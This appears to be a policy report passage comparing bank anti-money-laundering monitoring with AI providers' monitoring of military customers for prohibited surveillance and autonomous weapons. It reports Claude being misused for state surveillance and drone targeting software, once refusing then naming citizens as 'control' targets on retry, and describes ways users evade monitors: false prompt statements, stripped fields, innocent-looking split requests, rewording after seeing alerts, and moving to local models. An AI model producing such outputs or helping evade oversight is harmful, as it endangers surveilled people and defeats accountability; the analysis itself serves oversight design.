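But the second premise is not always true, because some users write candid prompts. An analyst who asks for the home address of everyone at Saturday's march in Portland has supplied most of the supposedly missing facts. Lying is also risky for the customer. A false statement that all the data is foreign stays in the logs, where an inspector might find it, and a colleague who knows the truth could report it.

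The argument therefore shows that some violations cannot be recognised from the text, but not how many. Amodei estimated that the safeguards were "maybe 20% real" and, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'*, said that OpenAI's approaches "mostly do not work", but he based neither claim on a published measurement. He was also criticising a competitor that had just taken over a contract his company had lost.

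Amodei apologised for the memo's tone on March 5, a day after it became public. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he said that he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, that it "does not reflect my careful or considered views", and that it was an out-of-date assessment. The memo predated OpenAI's March 2 amendment. He didn't correct any specific claim, and he neither repeated nor withdrew the point about context. Given that apology, it would be unfair to treat the 20 percent figure as Anthropic's considered estimate. The argument can still be judged on its merits, and Mowshowitz, who regretted other parts of the memo, called its technical points "mostly correct and quite good".

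The restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude have to work from the same incomplete information as OpenAI's classifiers. Amodei was equally dismissive of a classifier that Palantir had offered Anthropic, supposedly to block certain uses. He took it as an attempt to placate unhappy employees.

### What longer records can show

A monitor can judge a prompt together with the material around it and the account's other requests. Government software often sends a model much more than the user's question, and this may include system instructions, which tell the model what job it is doing, and fields copied from a database. A model can also make tool calls, which are requests to other programs to run a search, open a file or carry out an action. The volume and repetition of requests can also reveal their purpose. One request to match a name with a phone could be part of a search for a missing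 soldier, but an account that matches the same 300 names every night and saves the results is keeping people under surveillance, even if the monitor can't yet identify them.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can leave especially long records. The district court noted that Claude can carry out tasks without ongoing user direction when it has access to tools. To do so, it has to look up information that a human analyst might already know and never type. A complete log would show every file the agent opened, every search it ran and the results.

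In the location example, such a log could settle most of the uncertainty. The agent might open a file with the broker's name in one column, look up the 300 people in a personnel or immigration database, and find that nearly all of them are citizens. To mislead the monitor, a user would have to alter the databases, which is much harder than adding a false sentence to a prompt. The log might not show whether a court had approved the search, so the provider would still lack proof of a violation, but it would have enough evidence to open an inquiry, which is all that detection requires.

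The log is less useful if the customer removes the identifying fields first. Classified networks often give each program only the data it needs, so an agent might legitimately receive records on 300 numbered people with no names or citizenship column. A monitor therefore couldn't treat the missing fields as a sign of deceit.

Records may settle the translation example, depending on what accompanies the calls. US intelligence reports commonly replace an American's name with a label such as "U.S. person 1". A monitor that saw this label would know that an American was involved, but would also have reason to think that someone had applied the privacy rules. A database field giving the legal authority for each interception would be more useful. If the model receives only the speech or a transcript, the monitor can't determine that authority, whether there are 400 calls or 10,000.

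In the ranking example, what the provider can detect depends on whether the model takes the next step itself. If an agent can assign a target to a weapon through a tool call, the log will record the assignment and its timing. If the weapon system accepts the target half a second after the model first identifies it, no person reviewed that choice. A gap of 20 seconds is harder to interpret, because an operator might have studied the image or just pressed a button. If the model only returns a ranked list to another program, its log ends before the decision, and the provider would need the other program's records. Many customers would separate the two programs for ordinary engineering reasons, not to hide anything.

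Agent logs can also reveal violations that nobody planned. An analyst might ask for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the agent might follow the chain far enough to compile files on 200 Americans. The prompt would look harmless, and only the log would show what the agent had collected. Anthropic warned the Department about this kind of accident. Under OpenAI's wording, the accident might become a violation only when someone noticed the files and decided to use them.

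Mowshowitz replied differently to the memo. He presumed that OpenAI planned to catch a customer that broke the rules often, even if it missed any particular violation, and that the risk of exposure would deter the customer. OpenAI's engineers on site could investigate when a classifier raised an alarm. By his account, the memo had warned that such engineers could cover only a small fraction of queries.

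Simple arithmetic can support his reply. Suppose each prohibited request has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing its purpose, perhaps through a careless remark or a telltale field. After 300 requests, the chance that at least one has revealed it is about 95 percent. These assumptions are plausible for an office where dozens of analysts write their own prompts, at least if they don't divide the work so that each request looks innocent.

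It is much less plausible for an automated system that fills in the same template every time. If the template leaves out the speakers' nationality, the 300th request reveals no more about it than the first. Both prohibited uses suit this kind of automation, because a programme that tracks a whole population can't have an analyst write a fresh prompt for each person, and an autonomous weapon has no analyst who might make a careless remark.

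## How banks monitor transactions and what the record shows

Banks face much the same difficulty as a monitor reading prompts. A $30,000 transfer to a company in Hong Kong looks the same whether it pays for refrigerators or moves a drug gang's proceeds, because the payment itself doesn't contain the facts needed to distinguish them. US banks have nevertheless had to help the government find criminal money for more than fifty years. The results give some idea of how well a private company can police its customers' purposes with the law's support.

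### One alert from start to finish

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and send the government reports that help it investigate crime. Banks must also maintain a compliance programme with internal controls, trained staff, a named person in charge and independent audits, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A hypothetical florist in Cleveland can illustrate how the system works.

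When the florist opens a business account, the bank verifies her identity and asks what kind of payments to expect. She says the shop takes about $12,000 a month in cash and buys its flowers from American growers. The bank keeps her answers to compare with later payments.

In the spring, the florist deposits $14,000 in cash in one day. The bank must file a currency transaction report when cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The report identifies the person who brought the money and anyone she was acting for, and it doesn't imply suspicion. The bank has to add up smaller deposits that it knows belong together, and it must also report customers who seem to be structuring, or splitting their cash to avoid the report. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The adjusted figure would have been about $72,880 by 2023, but because the threshold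 hasn't moved, an ordinary shop can now exceed it after a good weekend.

Over the next three weeks, the florist deposits another $96,000 in cash and wires $90,000 to an electronics trader in Hong Kong. The bank's software checks payments against a set of rules, which bankers call scenarios. One rule flags foreign transfers that closely follow large cash deposits, and another flags cash far above what the customer said to expect. Both match, so the software raises an alert. The alert shows that the florist's payments don't fit the business she described, but it doesn't establish that a crime has occurred.

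A reviewer opens the alert. She can see the account's history, the florist's earlier answers and the name of the company in Hong Kong, and she may ask the florist where the cash came from. Most alerts end here. In this case, the florist says she was buying refrigerated cabinets but doesn't send an invoice, so the reviewer passes the case to an investigator. Banks must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, and the investigator has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or SAR. If the payments continue, the bank should file another report on day 150, according to a timetable published by NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions.

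In the SAR, the bank describes the payments and explains why they look suspicious. It doesn't have to prove a crime, and it may never find out whether there was one.

The bank must not reveal to the florist that the report exists. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that administers the Act, issued the statement with four banking regulators. The bank may still discuss the payments with her, or tell her that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report was filed. Since 1992, federal law has also shielded banks from customers' lawsuits over these reports,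 so the florist can't win damages even if she really was buying cabinets.

The SAR goes into a FinCEN database along with reports from other banks, casinos, brokers and money transfer firms. The florist's bank knows of only one customer who pays the Hong Kong trader. A detective who searches the database for the trader's name might find that three other banks have reported a nail salon, a car wash and a phone shop for paying the same trader. She can then ask a court for access to the owners' phones and try to learn where the cash came from, which no bank could have discovered from the payments.

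According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies had direct access to its search tool. These agencies, together with federal agencies that link the data to their own systems, ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. In 2020, over 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies could search the database directly, compared with only 1 percent of local ones, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

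Investigators can also ask banks about suspects. In fiscal 2025, they sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects, and financial institutions returned 64,259 positive responses. More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information about possible laundering with one another. If the florist had an account at a second bank, the two banks could share what they knew.

### What the reports achieve

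Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. SARs were up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower figure of 4.1 million SARs for calendar 2025, of which 2.19 million came from banks and credit unions. The two totals probably count different things, because filings were growing by about 8 percent a year and the three-month difference between the fiscal and calendar years can't explain a gap of 700,000.

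Both totals measure effort rather than results, and a rise could mean more crime, better monitoring or more anxious banks. The law firm King & Spalding complains of unnecessary "defensive" SARs, which banks file mainly to protect themselves from criticism. Banks have an incentive to file them because a regulator can punish a bank for failing to file a report but will rarely punish it for filing a useless one. In 2018, Greg Baer told the Senate on behalf of large banks (*Testimony of Greg Baer*) that examiners judged them on measures such as the number of alerts and SARs because the examiners did not know what the reports had led to.

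The best-known figures on what happens to alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement's responses, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related compliance work.

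The trade association wants lighter rules, and these numbers support its case, but they don't capture all the benefit of SARs. Police can read a SAR without contacting the bank, or come across it two years later while investigating someone else. The 96 percent of SARs without a follow-up may include real crimes that nobody had time to pursue. The 24 alerts in 25 that led to no SAR weren't all false alarms either, because a launderer with a convincing invoice can satisfy a reviewer.

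The 4 percent figure is also nearly a decade old, yet the Bank Policy Institute was still citing it in April 2024. FinCEN's data for fiscal 2025 allow a rough check. About 20,000 SARs that year, or about 0.4 percent of the total, named people whom the FBI was investigating under five programmes covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational organised crime. The share of useful reports must be higher, since other agencies also use them and a report may matter to a later case, but there is no good estimate of how much higher.

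Investigators use the reports and speak well of them. More than 72 percent of the federal law enforcement staff GAO surveyed for its 2020 study had used them in investigations. In FinCEN's own fiscal 2025 survey, 91 percent of respondents who searched the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But only about 1,400 users completed that survey, and FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. People who find the database useful may also be more willing to respond.

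The criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, publish more informative figures. Almost 89 percent of their investigations in fiscal 2025 had a bank filing associated with the main subject, but only 11.7 percent originated from a filing. The first figure is weak evidence that filings help, because businesses generate more than 20 million cash reports a year, and a suspect who runs a shop may well have one whether or not it helps the case. The second is better evidence that reports uncover crimes investigators weren't already looking for. Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the Act, points out that this share has fallen for four years in a row. Reports might be getting worse, or agents might be finding more cases in other ways.

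GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. If the reporting threshold had kept up with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports each year. The study did not cover intelligence agencies, and law enforcement may not have learned anything from the reports it opened. Unread reports could still have some value if the prospect of being reported keeps criminals from using banks, but access records can't measure that.

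Banks get little help in telling useful reports from useless ones. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2019 review, found that banks did not regularly receive feedback on their reports, and a 2022 GAO report called for better Justice Department statistics on how the reports are used. Without that information, a bank can't easily adjust its rules to find more of what the police want. The Cleveland bank may raise alerts about florists for years without learning whether any of them did anything wrong.

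Estimates of how much criminal money governments seize are the closest thing to a measure of overall success. The usual starting point is a 2011 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1 percent of laundered money, probably around 0.2 percent. According to an opinion piece in American Banker for the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, the system catches "as little as 1%". These figures are less precise than they look because the total amount of laundered money is itself an estimate of something that criminals hide. Seizure also differs from detection because a bank might report a launderer promptly and the police might convict him after the money has gone. The estimates leave out criminals who avoid banks because they expect to be caught.

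Authorities do much better when a victim complains. In fiscal 2025, a FinCEN programme that traces money stolen in online frauds and sent abroad received reports of more than $362.6 million in thefts, and FinCEN's partners froze half of it. Fraud victims can complain because they usually notice that their money is gone, but people under secret surveillance have no such warning.

The figures cover only what banks flagged, and a bank can't calculate how much laundering it missed from the cases it caught. Some of the best evidence of missed laundering comes from an outside investigation into one bank's failures.

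### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It had monitoring software, compliance staff and a reporting process, but from January 2018 to April 2024 its automated monitoring excluded 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, including most cheques and many domestic electronic transfers. In its announcement, republished by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the Justice Department describes the exclusion as intentional.

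Senior executives refused to let the bank's budget grow each year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm", even as its profits and risks increased. The bank added no monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, while it introduced new services such as Zelle, which lets people send each other money almost instantly. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. Some branches were told to stop filing internal reports about certain suspicious customers.

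Three laundering networks took advantage of this. One moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely in cash, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so they would keep processing its deposits. A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. A third network moved about $39 million by depositing money in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. Five employees helped by issuing dozens of cards.

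Better software would not have prevented all of this, because an insider can defeat a standard form as easily as an automated rule. The first network's deposits were often far above $10,000, so they required a cash report regardless of what the software flagged. In those reports, employees failed to identify the person who had brought in the money, which might have led investigators to the network.

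The TD Bank case also shows that outsiders learn little from knowing that a monitor exists. Prosecutors said that parts of the bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper", and an outsider could have mistaken a low count of alerts for a sign of honest customers. Coverage, the share of traffic that the monitor examines, would have been more informative. A monitor that examines only 8 percent of traffic, and detects 95 percent of the violations in that share, will find fewer than 8 percent of all violations if they are spread evenly. It will find fewer still if violators know what it skips. OpenAI has published no coverage figure for its classifiers on classified networks.

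TD Bank didn't disclose its wrongdoing voluntarily. Outsiders could establish the extent of the failure because they had legal power to examine the bank's records. The Justice Department sought the maximum daily fine for lacking a working programme, up to $500,000, for the first time, according to a speech by Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* puts the total penalties from the department and other regulators at about $3 billion, and adds that the bank had to accept a cap on its assets. Even with these government powers, the daily fine covered a period of almost ten years.

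### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Since the TD Bank case, the government has mostly reduced, or proposed to reduce, what companies and banks have to report. A March 2025 rule exempted about 99 percent of the companies that would have had to report their owners to FinCEN, according to GAO. FinCEN made the exemption for US companies permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The exemption makes it harder for an investigator to find out who is behind a shell company.

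Banks still have to identify the owners of their business customers, but on November 19, 2026, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring a new check each time an existing business customer opens another account. FinCEN estimates that businesses and other legal entities open 5.46 million accounts a year, according to Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026).

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators also clarified that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a SAR. A Treasury official said the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". If the florist's reviewer had accepted the story about the cabinets, she could have closed the alert without writing down her reasons. Skipping this record saves work on millions of harmless alerts, but it leaves auditors with less evidence of whether reviewers dismiss alerts too easily.

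In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a larger reform of the rules for banks' monitoring programmes, which replaces a draft from 2024 and is not yet final. Once a bank has set up an effective programme, regulators would generally take serious action only over a "significant or systemic failure" in running it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The proposal also encourages banks to experiment with AI and to give investigators useful information. TD Bank would presumably still have faced serious action, since its failure involved 92 percent of its transaction volume.

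Thomson Reuters warns that AI agents may produce a surge of suspicious activity reports (SARs) before anyone has settled whether the existing ones lead to worthwhile results. The time it takes to write a report is one of the few practical limits on defensive filing, and a program that can write a plausible one in seconds removes that limit.

Pressure is also growing to raise the old dollar thresholds. In October 2025, senators introduced a bill that would raise the cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and some SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). The April proposal left the thresholds alone, but lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director about them in July (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and more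 allowance for long-standing customers (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Doubling both thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 but their SARs by only 21 percent, according to FinCEN's analysis for GAO's 2020 study.

In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

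FinCEN still requires intensive reporting in some places. Under an order it renewed in September, money transfer businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the border must report cash transactions of as little as $1,000 until March 2027. The order used to cover whole counties but now applies only to particular postal codes. The government appears to prefer intensive reporting in places it has reason to suspect over light reporting everywhere. FinCEN also continues to penalize violations, and in August it fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful ones.

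### What a model provider has in common with a bank

Bank monitoring depends on five features, and a provider with a military customer has at best a partial version of each.

| Feature | US bank | Model provider with a military customer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to monitor | Yes, backed by fines and prosecution | No equivalent duty; the bans are contract terms |
| Standard data | Amounts, dates and parties, plus the customer's expected business | Mostly free text, though agent logs can be more regular |
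| Full sight of each transaction | Yes, if the bank chooses to look | Anthropic had none on Claude Gov; OpenAI may have it in the cloud; none on air-gapped machines |
| A body that receives reports | FinCEN, which pools them for investigators | No equivalent |
| A state that wants violations found | Usually | Uncertain, because the suspect is part of the state |

US banks are legally required to monitor transactions, so a customer who dislikes monitoring can't switch to one that has lawfully dropped it. Customers will still look for the weakest programme, as the launderers who favoured TD Bank did. The Department of War, by contrast, can negotiate terms with each AI supplier and replace one that refuses them, as it did with Anthropic. A provider that insists on strict monitoring therefore risks losing the contract to a less demanding competitor. A legal duty on every supplier would remove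 that disadvantage, but the government would have to impose monitoring on its own use of AI.

Standard data lets banks use fairly simple rules. The software can compare the florist's deposits with her expected cash because both are amounts in dollars. A prompt has no fixed field for the nationality of the people in a file or the legal authority for collecting it. A provider could ask the customer to attach those facts to each job, much as a bank asks for the source of funds. That would make it easier to spot honest mistakes and to prove later that someone lied. But the provider would still depend on the person filling in the form, and TD Bank's employees left out the most important entry.

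A bank sees each payment because it carries the payment out. OpenAI's classifiers could similarly screen each request, provided the customer can't route requests around them. But a bank sees the whole of a suspicious transaction it has to report, while a request to a model may be a small part of a prohibited use, as when the model ranks targets for a separate weapon system.

AI providers have no body like FinCEN to report to. The florist's bank doesn't have to find out where the cash came from, because it can pass its suspicion to someone with the power to investigate. An OpenAI engineer who found a suspicious search of location data would need the same kind of help to learn whether a court had approved it. If several providers each saw part of the same surveillance programme, nobody would have the job of combining what they saw. The bank can also keep its SAR secret from the florist, but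 an AI provider would find secrecy much harder when the suspect controls the network. An administrator who could read the alerts could work out which requests triggered them and reword the next ones.

All of these features depend on the government wanting to find the crime. It made reporting a legal duty, designed the forms, built the database and protected banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. It has been much less open to questions about its own use of AI, as Anthropic found.

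Different parts of the state have different interests, however. Congress, the courts and senior officials may want to know about a violation that the office responsible would prefer to hide. The comparison with banks works best when an analyst or a small unit breaks the Department's own rules, because the Department's leaders then have a reason to want the report. If those leaders ordered the surveillance themselves, the provider is more like a bank that has to report a customer's suspicious transactions to that same customer.

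## What monitoring by AI companies has caught, and how often alarms would be false

AI companies have no duty comparable to a bank's to look for misuse, but they monitor their commercial services anyway and have caught state agencies using them for surveillance. Their record is the best available guide to what monitoring might achieve on a classified network.

### How providers monitor ordinary traffic

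Anthropic's engineers check conversations in two stages, because running a second large model over every one would be expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing power, screens all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a more compute-intensive check, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. Engineers can make the first stage very sensitive, because the exchanges it flags are only sent for a second check. In an earlier version of the system, about a tenth of all traffic went to the second stage.

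The finished system flagged 0.05 percent of live traffic when it ran without blocking anything. The previous generation had refused 0.38 percent. The paper doesn't separate real attempts from false alarms, but people seeking help with such weapons are presumably so rare that nearly all the flags were false. Anthropic also had testers attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. None found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system is evidently hard to fool, but nobody knows what share of real violations it catches.

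A classifier's false alarm rate also depends on whether the provider would rather flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from 2026, the request goes to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such fallback. The remaining sessions, up to 5 percent, could be a hundred times the flag rate of the weapons system, although sessions and single exchanges aren't quite comparable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cyber requests and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless ones.

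Some false alarms become obvious only when someone looks at many conversations together. Anthropic built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic correctly identified these conversations as harmless by using "hierarchical summarization", which reviews many flagged conversations together.

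Human investigators handle the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information among their sources of leads, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds reports from users. Investigators can also study the account, including when it is active, the language of its prompts, and whether it uses a virtual private network (VPN) to hide its location. Rival companies sometimes share tips, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

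Most enforcement is far more routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because only about one ban in 28 led to an appeal and people banned by mistake may have switched to another chatbot instead.

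### Surveillance work that providers found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, nicknamed "Peer Review", whose users were writing what looked like sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The pitches claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. The users wrote in Chinese and worked during Chinese business hours, which helped OpenAI work out where they were but would also be true of many harmless customers. OpenAI learned their purpose from the pitches. One user also asked ChatGPT to debug code for the tool, and the code named a version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, as the model that would do the analysis. OpenAI could see people advertising and debugging the tool, but not whether anyone had used it.

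Later cases followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), whose title refers to the People's Republic of China, reported on a user who wanted a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs but didn't ask ChatGPT to build it. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported on another group, which asked for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". The group's other prompts, about petitioners, police incidents and crowd movements in Shanghai, used the vocabulary of China's public security system.

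OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who was also exposed by paperwork. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of its progress only because the user returned about two weeks later for help polishing a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports described how the police monitored and profiled dissidents, partly with AI models on their own machines.

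The largest surveillance system in these reports belongs to Mali. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to build it for the state intelligence service. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. The user asked Claude to remove a warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. A provider can rarely learn this much about legal authority from a request. The system runs on the customer's own machines with local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, the user's engineering work stopped but the surveillance continued. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that other actors had also moved to open-source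 models when the company's safeguards got in their way.

Anthropic intervened earlier against a commercial vendor that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The vendor gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the vendor had used the platform's later stages against real targets.

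Chinese security offices used Claude for the surveillance itself. One local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for details such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, so anyone who used the prompt revealed the purpose. In a separate operation against religious groups, a user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

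Even so, Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against the Chinese security offices. In one case, Claude refused to write a report, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused explicit profiling requests from two Iranian units, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software, which can look much like ordinary programming.

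Another case is close to the other disputed ban, on autonomous weapons. From mid-May 2026, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. A small language model on each drone could select targets, including a class labelled "person", and order the detonation without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Eight of the team's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. If the drones had flown, they would have used the onboard model, so Anthropic would not have seen the attack.

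Providers seem to detect prohibited uses best while someone is building a system, because the builder has to explain what it should do. Nobody needs to repeat that explanation once the system works. It is less clear what led investigators to look at these accounts. Anthropic usually says only that it found the activity through internal investigations, and OpenAI mostly describes what the accounts contained. The reports are therefore better evidence of what a human investigator can work out from an account's full contents than of what an automated monitor will detect on its own.

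They also contain no information about the cases the companies missed. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024, which could be most of those on its service or a tiny fraction. It called its October cases a "limited snapshot", and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new. Careless users are probably overrepresented, since a police analyst who kept the purpose out of every prompt would be less likely to appear in a threat report. Some violators also look for places where the provider keeps no records. One platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models tried to hide the content of their requests by sending them through a service with no data retention.

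### How many alarms would be real

On a classified network, a monitor would have to find a few violations among a great deal of permitted work. Suppose it checks 1,000,000 sessions, 20 of which serve a prohibited use, and it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It would raise 18 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 279 would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need about seven months to review them all. By comparison, large US banks filed a report on about 1 alert in 25.

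All of these inputs are invented, because no provider has published real ones for a classified network. The table shows how much the answer depends on them. Its second and third rows use the 0.05 percent flag rate of Anthropic's weapons system and the 5 percent upper limit for Fable 5 at launch.

| What the monitor judges | Prohibited | Permitted cases wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
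|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 sessions | 20 | 0.5% | 18 | about 5,000 | 1 in 279 |
| 1,000,000 sessions | 20 | 0.05% | 18 | about 500 | 1 in 29 |
| 1,000,000 sessions | 20 | 5% | 18 | about 50,000 | 1 in 2,779 |
| 2,000 projects | 2 | 0.5% | 1.8 | about 10 | 1 in 7 |

A better detection rate would barely change these results. If the monitor in the top row caught all 20 violations, 1 alarm in 251 would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth helps far more, but the weapons system achieves 0.05 percent on a subject that is fairly easy to recognise, since instructions for making nerve gas look the same whoever asks for them. Prohibited surveillance is harder to recognise because surveillance of Americans can look exactly like surveillance of foreigners.

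The bottom row shows the result if the monitor judges whole projects instead of sessions. If the million sessions belong to 2,000 projects, of which 2 are prohibited, a monitor with the same rates would raise about 1.8 true alarms and 10 false ones, and a small team could investigate all of them. A larger share of the alarms would be true because prohibited use is more common among projects (1 in 1,000) than among sessions (1 in 50,000).

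Error rates for projects, however, may differ considerably from those for sessions. Each project in this example has 500 sessions. If one flagged session were enough to flag the project, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of sessions would flag about 92 percent of innocent projects. Counting the flags in each project would work much better. An innocent project would collect 2.5 false flags on average, while a prohibited project with ten prohibited sessions would collect about 11 flags in all. A monitor that raised an alarm at eight flags would catch about 99 percent of these prohibited projects and wrongly flag about 0.4 percent of innocent ones.

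That result depends on false flags being spread randomly across the projects, and they probably wouldn't be. An office that lawfully ranks targets every day would set off the same false alarm every day, much as the nuclear classifier kept reacting to the same news. If 20 legitimate targeting projects produced all 5,000 false flags, each would have 250, while the two prohibited projects would have about nine each. A reviewer would have to understand what each project was for, not just count its flags.

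### Why military traffic is harder

On a commercial service, the subject of a request can be enough to justify an investigation. One of Anthropic's weapons cases involved a Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites in the order they should be attacked, and its default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic bans weapons development on its commercial service, so it could close the account without knowing who would make the final decision to attack. A very similar request from an American officer planning to suppress enemy radars would be permitted. Anthropic recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development to its commercial service, and on a military network they could constantly flag permitted work.

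Clues about the user lose their value too. In the commercial cases, a hidden location, a false identity or police vocabulary helped show that a state agency was behind an account. On the Department's network, every user works for the state or one of its contractors, and the customer has already checked who they are. An analyst who secretly tracks American activists may have the same kind of account and working hours as a colleague who tracks foreign spies.

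It is also hard to train a classifier to tell permitted uses from prohibited ones. Engineers usually train and test classifiers on labelled examples of both. On a classified network, the real prompts are secret, and so are many of the facts needed to label them, such as the legal authority for a search. There may also be no known examples of a violation.

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier without secret examples. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts it had generated, some worrying and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores were right, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying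 prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The test found no false positives, but it was too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at just over 300, and the published accuracy figures imply that only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a 9 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. On live traffic, the classifier did make mistakes, with the conversations about the Middle East. Few people discuss nuclear weapons on a commercial service, so even a 3 percent error rate on that subject would produce few alarms. Military users discuss targets and surveillance all the time, so a similar error rate on those subjects would produce many more.

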